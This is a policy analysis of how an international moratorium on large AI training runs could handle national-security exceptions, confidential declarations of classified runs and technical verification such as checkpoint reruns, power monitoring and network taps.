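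China's reply, a February 2026 paper, was hostile but did not name the United States. It warned that "abuse of security exceptions" was eroding the foundations of the trading system, according to Kanth (2026), in *US, EU, China clash over core rules in "foundational issues" proposals*. China was one of the winning parties in the steel case, and in December 2022 it filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips, which the United States defended on national-security grounds. But China has also cited its own security to restrict exports of gallium and rare earths, so its support for review may be limited.

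*MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the African Group wants strict multilateral rules on security measures, while Britain wants a solution that satisfies everyone. The European Union's position is less clear. It argued in the Russian case that panels may review the exception, but Naidu lists no EU position on the American proposal. Kanth reports that the EU asked in a later paper whether the exceptions to equal treatment leave enough room for economic security. *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (European Union, 2026) explains why the EU refused consultations with Russia in a trade dispute and describes the EU's trade restrictions as protecting its essential security interests. An unnamed official told Kanth that the American proposal was "a seemingly dangerous change" that would put any action by Washington beyond challenge.

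By late 2026 the proposal had made no progress. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that the Yaoundé conference produced no meaningful outcome on reform. In October members were still discussing how to organise their talks, and they now hope for some result at the next ministerial conference in 2028, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports her saying on 30 November that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations. Other members can't enforce a ruling against the United States, which can't get its interpretation adopted.

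The United States seems unlikely to accept stronger review of its military AI than of its steel tariffs. China might not accept such review either. It does not recognise the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), and it refused to take part in the South China Sea arbitration, which it lost to the Philippines in 2016. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in 1985, during the Nicaragua case. Both governments would therefore have to consent specifically to any court that a moratorium used.

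### What a reviewer could establish about a classified run

Suppose both governments did consent, and the defence ministry from the first section trained its cyber model with 10^25 FLOP. Whether the ministry's exception would be judged justified depends largely on the standard of review.

| Standard | Precedent | Question for the reviewer | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | American proposal of 2026 | Did the state invoke the exception? | The ministry wins |
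| Good faith and plausibility | Russia and Saudi Arabia | Could the run plausibly serve the stated interest? | The ministry almost certainly wins |
| Reasonableness | *Whaling* | Do the size and design of the run fit its stated aim? | Depends on the training plan |
| Necessity | *Nicaragua* | Could the state have protected itself without the run? | The ministry may well lose |

The plausibility test would be very easy to pass, since a ministry can call almost any large training run defensive. A run could fail only if it had no visible link to security, as in the beoutQ case. A government would lose if it said it was training a shopping assistant, but a competent government would describe the project in terms of security.

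The reasonableness test from the whaling case looks much more promising. A reviewer could ask why the ministry needed 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^24, whether it first tried a smaller model or post-trained an existing one, and whether it changed its plans after seeing early results. Answering these questions would require technical experts, and the answers would not always be clear, but no one would have to decide how serious the threat is.

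All these tests need evidence, and if the treaty copied Article XXI(a), a state would be entitled to withhold that evidence. The ICJ faced this problem in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), about British warships that struck mines off Albania. Britain refused to produce its naval orders, citing secrecy. The Court did not hold the refusal against Britain, and judged the ships by what they had visibly done.

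Much less of a training run is visible from outside. Satellites and power records might show that a large data centre was busy, chip counts would put a ceiling on the run's size, and the diplomatic situation would mostly be public. But an outside observer could not learn from any of this what data the ministry used, what the model was for or whether a smaller one would have done. In the Russian case, the panel could fill the gaps in Russia's explanation from UN resolutions and news of a war, but there are no equivalent public sources for a secret data centre.

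The evidence rules may matter more than the choice of judge. A treaty could require the ministry to write down the aim, size and design of the run before it starts, and allow a reviewer to hold the ministry to that statement afterwards. It could also let the reviewer draw conclusions from a refusal to explain, which the judges in *Corfu Channel* declined to do. Intelligence agencies would dislike both rules, but *Djibouti v. France* suggests that a state can give a short explanation and still keep the file secret.

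### Emergencies in a lasting rivalry

The emergency test worked for Russia and Ukraine because something identifiable had happened in 2014. The rivalry between the United States and China has no clear beginning and may last for decades, so whether it qualified as an emergency would depend on which panel's definition the treaty used.

Under the 2019 definition, "heightened tension" is enough to justify an exception. IELP Blog called this a low standard at the time and suggested that any of the American military operations then under way would meet it. On that reading, the test would not stop the United States from invoking the exception on the day the moratorium began, and it probably would not stop China either, given the tension over Taiwan.

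The Hong Kong panel's definition requires relations to be at or near breakdown. The two presidents met twice in the autumn of 2026 and agreed on a dialogue about AI, so relations do not appear to be near breakdown. A government that needed months to train a defensive model would have to wait until relations reached that point to start. It might reasonably think that was too late and train in secret instead.

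The rule that blame is irrelevant makes sense for a trade panel, which should not decide who started a war, but in a moratorium it would let a state provoke a crisis, for example with a naval blockade, and then use that crisis to justify a training run. Drafters could deny the exception to a state that caused the emergency, but a reviewer would then have to assign blame for an international crisis, which neither government would probably allow.

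Under Article XXI, a state's measure must also be taken "in time of" an emergency. A transit ban can end when the emergency does, but a model trained during a three-week crisis would still exist afterwards. A time limit on the exception would therefore stop further training without removing what the state had gained.

A defence ministry would prefer to invoke the clause about supplying a military establishment, because it requires no emergency. A panel could decide objectively whether a training run supplied the armed forces, but the answer would nearly always be yes. Copying the clause into an AI treaty would therefore in effect create a general exemption for military work.

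Proof of cheating, such as the discovery of a large undeclared cluster of chips, would be a narrower trigger for an exception. The discovery would have a specific date, and the dispute would be about facts that inspectors could help establish rather than about the state of world politics. But someone would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and the accused state would deny cheating.

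### Rulings that arrive after the run

International courts and panels are slow compared with AI training.

| Case | First formal step | Ruling | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nicaragua v. United States* | April 1984 | June 1986 | 27 |
| *Djibouti v. France* | January 2006 | June 2008 | 29 |
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* | May 2010 | March 2014 | 46 |
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* | September 2016 | April 2019 | 31 |
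| Saudi Arabia, intellectual property | October 2018 | June 2020 | 20 |
| United States, steel (China's complaint) | April 2018 | December 2022 | 56 |
| United States, origin marking | October 2020 | December 2022 | 26 |

An exempt programme could complete eight consecutive 90-day runs in 26 months. The 26 months also start only when another government complains, and that government might not learn of a secret run until long after it had ended.

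Delay does less damage in trade disputes than in disputes over a training moratorium. If a panel finds a tariff illegal after two years, the state can remove it, and trade can recover. A state that loses a dispute over a training run can't untrain the model or prove that it has deleted every copy.

A late ruling could still authorise the other parties to respond, and it would clarify the clause for governments before the next dispute. It would also do much more to restrain a continuing programme than to deter a state planning one decisive training run. The whaling judgment took almost four years, but Japan was still hunting every season, so the order to revoke the permits could still prevent further hunts.

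Courts can act faster when they issue interim orders. Ukraine sued Russia at the ICJ on 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion, and on 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia ignored the order. Even if a state obeyed such an order promptly, 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 18 days, six times the MIRI draft's limit.

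Under the dispute procedure in MIRI's draft agreement, a state accused of a breach has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the procedure is modeled, allows ten days. Even in five days, the same 10,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. No plausible hearing could be fast enough to stop an unannounced run on a large cluster, so a review meant to prevent a run has to take place before it begins.

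### The veto in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets up an Executive Council with two members, the United States and China. The Council makes all proactive decisions by consensus, so either country can block any such decision, and each can also veto decisions of the technical body. The effect of the consensus rule depends on what the Council is being asked to do.

| Decision | Who must agree | If one government refuses |
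| --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | The run does not start |
| Inspect a suspected site | Both Council members | The inspection does not happen |
| Find that a state broke the treaty | Both Council members | There is no finding |
| Condemn an attack on a data centre as unjustified | Both Council members | There is no finding |

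Either government can stop the other's declared training runs, even those below the limit, without having to prove anything. Suspected cheating is harder to act on. If China believes that the Pentagon is training a forbidden model in Nevada, it can ask for a challenge inspection, but the United States sits on the Council that must approve the request. The draft's voting rules don't require a member to step aside when the site is its own, so the United States could use its seat to protect the site. China could do the same, and either could protect an ally.

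The Council also decides by consensus whether there was a violation, so a formal finding against either power is unlikely. The draft has no self-judging clause on training, but the voting rules have a similar effect for these two states.

Scher and colleagues based their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The WTO adopted a similar default in 1995. Under the old GATT system, a losing state could block the adoption of a panel report. Now a report takes effect unless a party appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. These rules haven't guaranteed results, since no state has ever requested a chemical challenge inspection and a losing state can now block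 a WTO report by appealing it. But they do place the burden on the state that wants to stop the review.

There is a reasonable case for MIRI's design. The two governments have most of the chips, and neither would join a body that could outvote it on a matter of security. The draft by Scher and colleagues also doesn't rely on the Council alone. The United States and China would each run independent verification through their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learns, unfiltered. If the United States vetoed an inspection in Nevada, China would take that as a bad sign.

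A refusal would be ambiguous, however, because the United States might refuse in order to hide a forbidden run or to protect an unrelated secret at the same site. China would then have to choose between accepting the refusal and acting on its own suspicion. The draft allows an attack on a data centre as a last resort, and requires only "credible evidence", not a finding by the Council. The Council reviews such an attack for necessity and proportion, again by consensus, and the attacker has a vote. So each power would judge its own compliance inside the Council and its rival's compliance outside it, where the remedies are far more dangerous.

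If the interested state lost its vote, the accuser would decide alone, because the council has only two members. Adding members under the present rule would only add vetoes. A simpler change would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both members object, so that in practice either could get one by asking. The draft's existing cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country would limit harassment. However, a host state could cause delay by misusing its power under the draft to reject individual inspectors.

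A finding of breach is harder to automate than an inspection, because one government's accusation should not be enough to establish a breach. The Council could add several states that neither power controls and decide such questions by majority vote, excluding the accuser and the accused. Both powers would probably resist this for the same reason that the United States resists WTO panels. They might more readily accept a body that only establishes facts, such as how many chips a site contained and how long they ran, and lets each government decide for itself whether the exception applied.

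## Declaring classified training runs in confidence

A body that establishes facts about training runs needs governments to supply some of those facts, and a government with a secret run will resist, though perhaps not because it is cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the openness needed to catch a cheat can also expose an honest state to attack, and that this is the main obstacle to arms control.

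### Openness and security

In their model, one state might secretly build a weapon, and another, the monitor, rewards it for not doing so. Let *λ* be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, *G* the gain from success compared with being caught, *k* the cost of trying, *S* the reward the state would lose, and *τ* the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. (Success reveals itself, because the state then uses its new strength to bargain.) Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state keeps the agreement when

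[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Suppose secret work has a 20 per cent chance of success, success is worth four times the reward, and trying costs a tenth of the reward. The monitor then needs at least a 63 per cent chance of detecting the work. The more valuable the weapon, the higher that chance must be.

A state also puts its security at risk if it shows the monitor too much. Inspectors looking for one weapon also notice air defences, stocks and weak points. Beyond some level of openness, the monitor would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. If catching cheats requires more openness than that, no inspection scheme works for both sides.

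Governments can verify an arms limit without revealing secrets to inspectors when they can count each other's weapons from outside. The naval treaties between the world wars limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide. The same powers never agreed on limits for aircraft and armies, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were.

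Careful design can also help inspections protect secrets. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. It then realised that it could not accept them in its own factories, and the final treaty was less intrusive. American negotiators devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile at a missile plant without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

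### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed UN inspectors, and the United States concluded that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman, who rely heavily on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself from the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and the palaces large enough to hide weapons work were also his homes. Almost all the obstructed visits involved such places.

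Saddam had good reason to worry. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had also used the UN commission's work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing that hit some of the security organisations they had tried to inspect. Iraq never let that commission return. The UN replaced it with a new body that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

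The Iraq case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Iraq was hiding a real biological weapons programme until 1995, so some of its early obstruction did conceal weapons work. Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have opened up fully and avoided war. But UN inspectors searched a presidential palace in December 2002, and the United States still invaded the following March. Most governments also have less to fear from inspectors than Saddam did. Other factors affect whether rivals agree, too. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

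### What a rival would learn about an AI site

AI seems to be a hard case. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point to two features of a technology that worsen the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is part of many other activities, those inspections expose more unrelated secrets. Military and commercial models run on the same chips, and a data centre that trains a military model may also process intercepted calls or help to plan operations.

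Declaring a data centre's location could help a rival sabotage or attack it, but adds little risk if the rival already knows where it is. Intelligence services can probably find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents without a declaration. They might miss a site of 1,000, so declaring one that small could reveal it.

The number of chips indicates how large a model the state could train and, like the size of Britain's stocks, may reveal an embarrassing shortage. The dates and purpose of a training run reveal the state's intent. For example, a rival that knows a cyber model will be ready in May can repair its networks or strike before then.

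### What to declare and what to withhold

A declaration should help other states judge compliance without helping them do harm. It should therefore give the site, chips, maximum FLOP, dates, broad purpose and responsible official. It should leave out the training data, methods, model parameters and operational use, because other states can calculate how large the run could be without them.

An intercepted message in the training data could show a rival which of its lines the agency was tapping. Anyone with a copy of the parameters can run the model. A description of how the model is used in operations might name the networks the state plans to attack. Sharing the training methods would damage the moratorium as well as the state, because a rival that learned a more efficient one could build a better model within the same limit.

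Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors can't check this from a short form that leaves out the methods. They would have to read the code on site, or the parties would have to drop the check for classified runs.

The state should declare a classified run before it starts. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the parties could report many changes in their forces up to five days after they happened, according to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*. That is fast enough for missiles, but a large cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's limit before the report was due. A better model is a related agreement that required Washington and Moscow to give each other 14 days' notice of one major bomber exercise a year. It is summarised in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*,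 a US government commentary posted online by the Federation of American Scientists.

Negotiators can also make a field less precise instead of removing it. According to FAS, Soviet officials worried that exact coordinates would have military value, so START I generally gave positions only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so a position could be more than 900 metres off. If two similar sites were too close together to tell apart, the other side could ask for more information. Rounding would do little to protect a large data centre, since anyone could find it on a satellite image of the area, but it might help protect a small cluster inside a military base.

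### Who should receive the declaration

Washington and Moscow sent their START data directly to each other and put the coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement that they promised not to publish. The United States did not normally classify such information about its own sites, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep its sensitive locations from the public. The US Senate received the full text with a classified analysis. START expired in 2009, but the US Department of Defense still leaves corrections to the coordinates off its treaty website. *Where is the New START data* (2011) points out that the 2010 successor treaty, New START, also kept coordinates and site diagrams from the public but let each side publish most of its own data.

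Direct exchange leaves no third party to leak the information, and it suits two states that insist on judging each other. It is harder with more members. If ten states all declared to one another, each round would take 90 separate transfers, and India might have to send its military training plans to Pakistan.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention submit their declarations to a secretariat. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, every member also routinely receives the others' declarations, because it needs them to judge compliance. More than 190 governments can therefore obtain them. Few defence ministries would tell that many governments when they planned to train a cyber model.

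Nuclear inspectors share less with other governments. Safeguards rules of the IAEA (2026) let staff disclose confidential information only to the director general and to colleagues authorised by the director general to have it for their work. The United States already requires nuclear licensees to let authorised IAEA representatives see relevant information that the government has classified for national security, under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025). The rule excludes the legal category that covers the design of nuclear weapons.

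The IAEA has had repeated disputes over leaks. Its confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours of going to member states. Iran had given the agency a confidential plan for future uranium enrichment, and it protested in July 2016 when the Associated Press published details. Such leaks are hard to trace because diplomats from many countries may have seen the same document.

After several Iranian nuclear scientists were killed between 2010 and 2012, Iranian officials suggested that the killers had used information from the IAEA. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that the agency had given scientists' names to Israel. Nobody has publicly proved either claim. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month, and Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. Distrust of the inspectors was part of the reason, which suggests that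 a government may shut inspectors out if it believes they leak, even if it is wrong.

Restricting declarations to a small cleared group would limit how many people could leak them. Each party could nominate a few officials, and the declaring state would see their names before they gained access. The OPCW has a similar safeguard. It must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. The United States and China would probably still want each other's declarations directly. Other parties could send theirs to the cleared group, which would tell the rest of the moratorium's members only that a run had taken place and whether any questions about it were open.

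### Storage, marking and disclosure

In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) uses three levels of secrecy, which a moratorium could adapt:

| OPCW level | Likely result of unauthorised disclosure | Possible use in a moratorium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | Some harm to a state or the treaty | Number of classified runs in each country |
| Protected | Substantial damage | The declaration itself |
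| Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security | Inspectors' notes and the full justification for a run |

The state that supplies information chooses its confidentiality level, and nobody may change that level without the state's written consent. The level determines how carefully staff must handle a document. At every level, readers need a work-related reason for access, and seniority alone is not enough. The secretariat marks each document, records who opened it and when, and uses codes instead of facility names where it can. To copy a Highly Protected document, a staff member normally needs the consent of an authorised senior colleague, and must number every copy.

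The state may keep a plan or photograph locked up on site if inspectors need it only for that facility. Inspectors may not record unrelated secrets they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the job, and the treaty forbids them to disclose secrets even after that.

These rules work less well when one state suspects another of cheating. Except for routine declarations, the OPCW's director-general generally needs a state's agreement before giving that state's confidential information to another state to clear up a dispute. The policy forbids states to use confidentiality to conceal a violation, but an accused state could still cause delay by refusing. A moratorium could require each state to agree, when it declares a run, that named reviewers may open its full justification if, for example, inspectors find extra chips or the run continues past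 its end date. The reviewers could then report whether the justification matched the evidence without publishing the justification itself.

The treaty also needs a procedure for leaks. At the OPCW, if a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly and can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. A special commission considers breaches that involve both a state and the organisation, but the organisation is not liable for what its staff disclose. These measures cannot make a leaked location secret again. A moratorium could bar the officials of a government that leaked information from reading further declarations. It should not release the injured state from its duty to declare, because a government that wanted to stop declaring could then arrange a leak of its own information.

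### The MIRI draft's unfiltered channel

The MIRI draft protects secrets better while inspectors are at the training site than after they leave. At the site, a log records what inspectors open, and they may not remove any data. But the technical body can also ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the model's parameters), including the finished model. Because it must pass everything to the United States and China unfiltered, it would have to give them those copies too.

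Suppose Japan trained a cyber model with 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would permit with approval. Read literally, the draft would let the technical body request the model and then require the body to pass it on to China. Scher and colleagues probably do not intend this, since the draft also tells the technical body to protect state secrets, but they do not say which rule takes priority.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and reveal only whether it was complying. However, they warn that a state might doubt the inspectors' impartiality or fear that its rival had spies among them. The unfiltered channel solves this problem by giving both Washington and Beijing everything, so no official can hide evidence of cheating and neither government has to wonder whether the other is getting more.

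Other parties would find this much harder to accept. Japan would in effect be declaring its military runs to Beijing, and Russia its own to Washington. Neither would have a right to see American or Chinese declarations in return. The draft lets the Council share sensitive information with other states that it invites to its discussions, but either Washington or Beijing could block the invitation. Members of the chemical treaty, by contrast, receive one another's declarations on equal terms.

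The channel could also discourage intelligence services from reporting what they know. If Britain reported a hidden data centre in China, the technical body would have to pass the report to Beijing, which might work out how Britain had found the site. Whistleblowers would face a similar danger. Under the draft, the technical body may reveal their identities only when strictly necessary, but this is hard to reconcile with a ban on withholding information from the two governments that many of them would be accusing.

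A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. The two powers could receive all declarations, chip counts and inspection results unfiltered, but not models, training data or the identities of sources. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention the "third party rule", under which an intelligence service may not pass on a secret without permission from the service that supplied it. The technical body could apply the same rule to tips, although it would then sometimes have to ask for an inspection without fully explaining why.

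### A specimen declaration

Suppose an invented state, Norland, may train one model with up to 10^25 FLOP under a security exception. Its defence ministry wants to use the exception for a cyber model and files this form:

| Field | Entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number and date | NOR-3, filed 15 February 2029 | A gap in the numbers would reveal a missing form, and 14 days' notice leaves time for questions |
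| Status | Exempt run | Other parties know that Norland is relying on the exception |
| Site | Facility N7, with its position to the nearest minute in a separate annex | The code hides the location if the form leaks, while cleared readers can still find the site |
| Chips | 4,000 H100-equivalents, not linked to any other cluster | Inspectors can count the chips and check the connections |
| Maximum training | 10^25 FLOP | This is the quantity that the exception limits |
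| Earlier training | None | Norland can't combine several allowances by resuming work on an old model |
| Dates | 1 March to 13 May 2029 | Together with the chip count, the dates limit the possible FLOP |
| Broad purpose | Cyber operations, from a fixed list | Norland commits itself to a purpose without naming a target |
| Responsible official | Deputy defence minister | Someone senior has to answer questions, and no engineer's name can reach an assassin |
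| Withheld | Data, methods, parameters and operational use | Readers know that Norland left these out on purpose |
| Full justification | 20 pages on aim, size and design, in a safe at N7 with one Norlandic lock and one treaty-body lock | Norland can't change its reasons afterwards, and the details stay on its territory |
| Marking and readers | Protected; 12 named readers with numbered copies | Investigators would have few people to question after a leak |
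| Advance consent | Reviewers may open the safe if inspectors find extra chips, if the run continues after 13 May or if Norland refuses an inspection | Norland can't block a review once it is under suspicion |
| Changes | Norland files a new form before any change | A report after the event could come too late |

The figures are consistent, because 4,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation would take 73 days to perform 10^25 operations. But with better utilisation and lower precision, the same chips could perform up to about five times as many in that period, so inspectors would need technical checks on what the chips had done. The purpose would be even harder to check, and the form would not help inspectors find a second data centre that Norland had never declared.

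## Proving facts about a classified run to a rival without revealing it

When Norland files its form, it makes two claims to its rivals. The first is that facility N7 will train a single cyber model with at most 10^25 FLOP, on the chips and dates listed. The second, which no field on the form covers, is that Norland is not carrying out another large training run elsewhere. A rival would want proof of both, because Norland could do exactly what it declared at N7 and still be training another model in secret.

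*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four checks. For declared work, inspectors have to check that the model really came from the computation the state describes, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. For undeclared work, they have to check that known data centres did nothing beyond what their owners reported, and that there are no hidden large data centres. Baker and colleagues judge an inspection scheme by the weakest of these checks, because a state that wanted to cheat would exploit that one.

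Most of the technical work concerns data centres that inspectors already know about, because a sensor has to sit near a chip and a cryptographic proof needs an owner willing to produce it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which designs a device for recording network traffic, puts undeclared chips "fully outside" its scope. Such methods still make it harder to use a known data centre for a secret run. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, adds that a secret laboratory might test new training methods on a few hidden chips and then want a large monitored cluster for the full run, and that a review of the training code there could expose those methods. But a state with enough hidden chips for the whole run would not need the monitored cluster.

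### Commitments to code, data and saved models

Norland can prove, without showing its records to anyone, that it has not rewritten them. It puts each file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find another file that produces the same string. Norland hashes its training code, each batch of data and its saved checkpoints, and sends the strings to its rival during the run. Cryptographers call this a commitment. If inspectors later examine a file, they hash it again and compare the result with the string Norland sent.

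A rival that suspected Norland of intercepting a particular message could hash its own copy and look for a match. To prevent this, Norland should add a long random number to each file before hashing it and keep the number secret. The rival then learns only how many records there are and when Norland made them.

Banks and software companies routinely use hash functions, so this step is ready now. But a commitment only stops Norland from changing its records later. Norland could have committed to false records, so someone has to check them against the actual computation.

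### Rerunning random segments

Suppose Norland saves 10,000 checkpoints at equal intervals. Each segment between consecutive checkpoints then covers 10^21 FLOP, which takes its 4,000 chips about ten minutes. Once Norland has committed to its records, the rival picks a segment at random. A separate computer loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, runs the committed code on the committed data, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end. A match shows that this code and data produce the second checkpoint from the first.

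The separate computer needs Norland's data and model, so the two governments have to agree on whose computer it is. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from MIRI, proposes using several. They would form a small, sealed group inside the owner's data centre, connected to the outside only by a few one-way links. Norland would trust one machine, the rival another and a third party the last. All would receive the same files and repeat the same work, and nothing would leave the group unless the machines' results matched. Both governments would see everything that did leave, which by default would be little more than a pass or a fail.

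Norland would still have to let a machine built by its rival read its secret data. Cankaya accepts that Norland could tolerate practically no leaks to the rival, and that even a few bits could matter.

Rounding might also keep an honest rerun from matching, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Cankaya proposes recording the type of chip, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many inputs they processed at once. With that information, Cankaya exactly reproduced the output of a model with 4 billion parameters. But that test involved running a model, and training one is a longer and more complicated computation.

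The rival does not need to rerun everything. If 5 per cent of the logged segments are false, a random segment is honest with probability 0.95, and 60 random segments are all honest with probability 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. So 60 reruns catch at least one false segment with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

They would repeat only 0.6 per cent of the run.

This calculation assumes that the rival chooses segments at random, that it chooses only after Norland has committed, that the log is long enough to treat the draws as independent, and that a rerun never passes a false segment. If reruns detected only four in five false segments, the probability would drop to about 91 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the log covers everything the chips did. This is the hardest condition to check, because sampling the log cannot reveal work that Norland left out of it.

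The smaller the share of false segments the rival wants to catch, the more segments it must rerun. Cankaya uses the same formula, which gives 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching a false share of 1 per cent, and 3,000 for a share of 0.1 per cent. The formula does not include the size of the data centre, but a forbidden run of a given size is a smaller share of a larger site's work. All the chips at Colossus 2 could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, so a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be 0.03 per cent of the site's work. The rival would need about 10,000 clean checks to rule out such a run with 95 per cent confidence.

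Baker and colleagues list another open problem, which is how to test for code and data designed to mislead a partial rerun. Even a perfect rerun would not establish what the model is for. Inspectors could put an AI auditor inside the sealed group to read the full justification for the run. Cankaya describes one such system, *Agentic Witnessing*, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. It could confirm, for example, that the training data consisted mostly of software flaws. It could not establish from the files whether Norland would use the model for defence, because that is a question about the future.

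### Measuring power and traffic from outside

A rival can learn something about a chip's work without touching its software. In an experiment published in November, Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) clamped a current probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson built a monitor using only recordings of permitted work, which meant running a finished model or standing idle. The monitor raised an alarm when the current looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson mixed 188 short bursts of training into ordinary work, the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

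This is an impressive result for a cheap sensor, but it comes from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The monitor also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is weak evidence of the true rate, but at that rate 4,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a real training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once.

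The method also depends on honest reference recordings. If a recording leaves out a kind of permitted work, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip does that work, so the inspectors know that something is wrong. A dishonest recording can cause the monitor to miss hidden training. Testing the monitor on known training exposes only some of these failures. Kimpson contrasts this method with two earlier ones, which learned from labelled examples of training and identified it with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Their detection rates fell against some disguises that were not in those examples, in one case to 43 per cent.

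A monitor of this kind would be of limited use at N7, where Norland admits to training. It would be more useful at Norland's other data centres, which are supposed to run only existing models.

Network taps record more than power sensors do. Data travels between servers as light in glass fibres, and a splitter can copy the light without interrupting it. In the designs by Cankaya and in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a simple device hashes the copied traffic and sends only the hashes to the rival. The rival can later demand that the sealed group of computers examine the traffic behind some of the hashes. Norland can compute the same hashes to check that the device sends nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

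Taps are better suited to running finished models than to training. A few hundred chips can run a model as a closed group, and a tap only has to watch the modest traffic in and out. A training run ties thousands of chips together, so inspectors must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the very fast links inside it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about whether splitters would work on those links.

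Baker and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence in what they call compute accounting. Inspectors use power readings to estimate how much computation the chips did, and reruns to confirm how much the declared work required. If the two totals agree to within a small margin, the chips at that site did too little other computation for a second run.

### Attesting hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

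Chips themselves could also provide evidence about a run. Many recent AI chips contain a secret key that signs a record of the software they have loaded, mainly so that cloud customers can check that nobody has tampered with it. In principle, a similar record could show a rival which code a chip ran and for how long. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the smallest margins of error, but they also see severe security problems, including that one side may distrust the chip's supplier. Neither China nor the United States is likely to trust signatures from the other's chips about the other's training runs.

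One alternative is a separate guarantee processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that wipes the secrets or disables the chip if someone breaks in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that one version could be ready and tested in under two years, and that owners could then add it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what such a processor might confirm, including the total FLOP, the training data (by its hashes) and that certain operations did not take place. Cankaya is much more pessimistic and wants researchers to give low priority to any processor that two rivals must both trust, partly because saboteurs can alter a chip during manufacture in ways that even an electron microscope can barely detect.

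A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the problem of trusted hardware. It is a mathematical procedure for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Norland could prove that its committed code, applied to its committed data, produced its committed checkpoint, without any foreign machine reading them. However, standard proof systems reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a defence ministry might consider secret.

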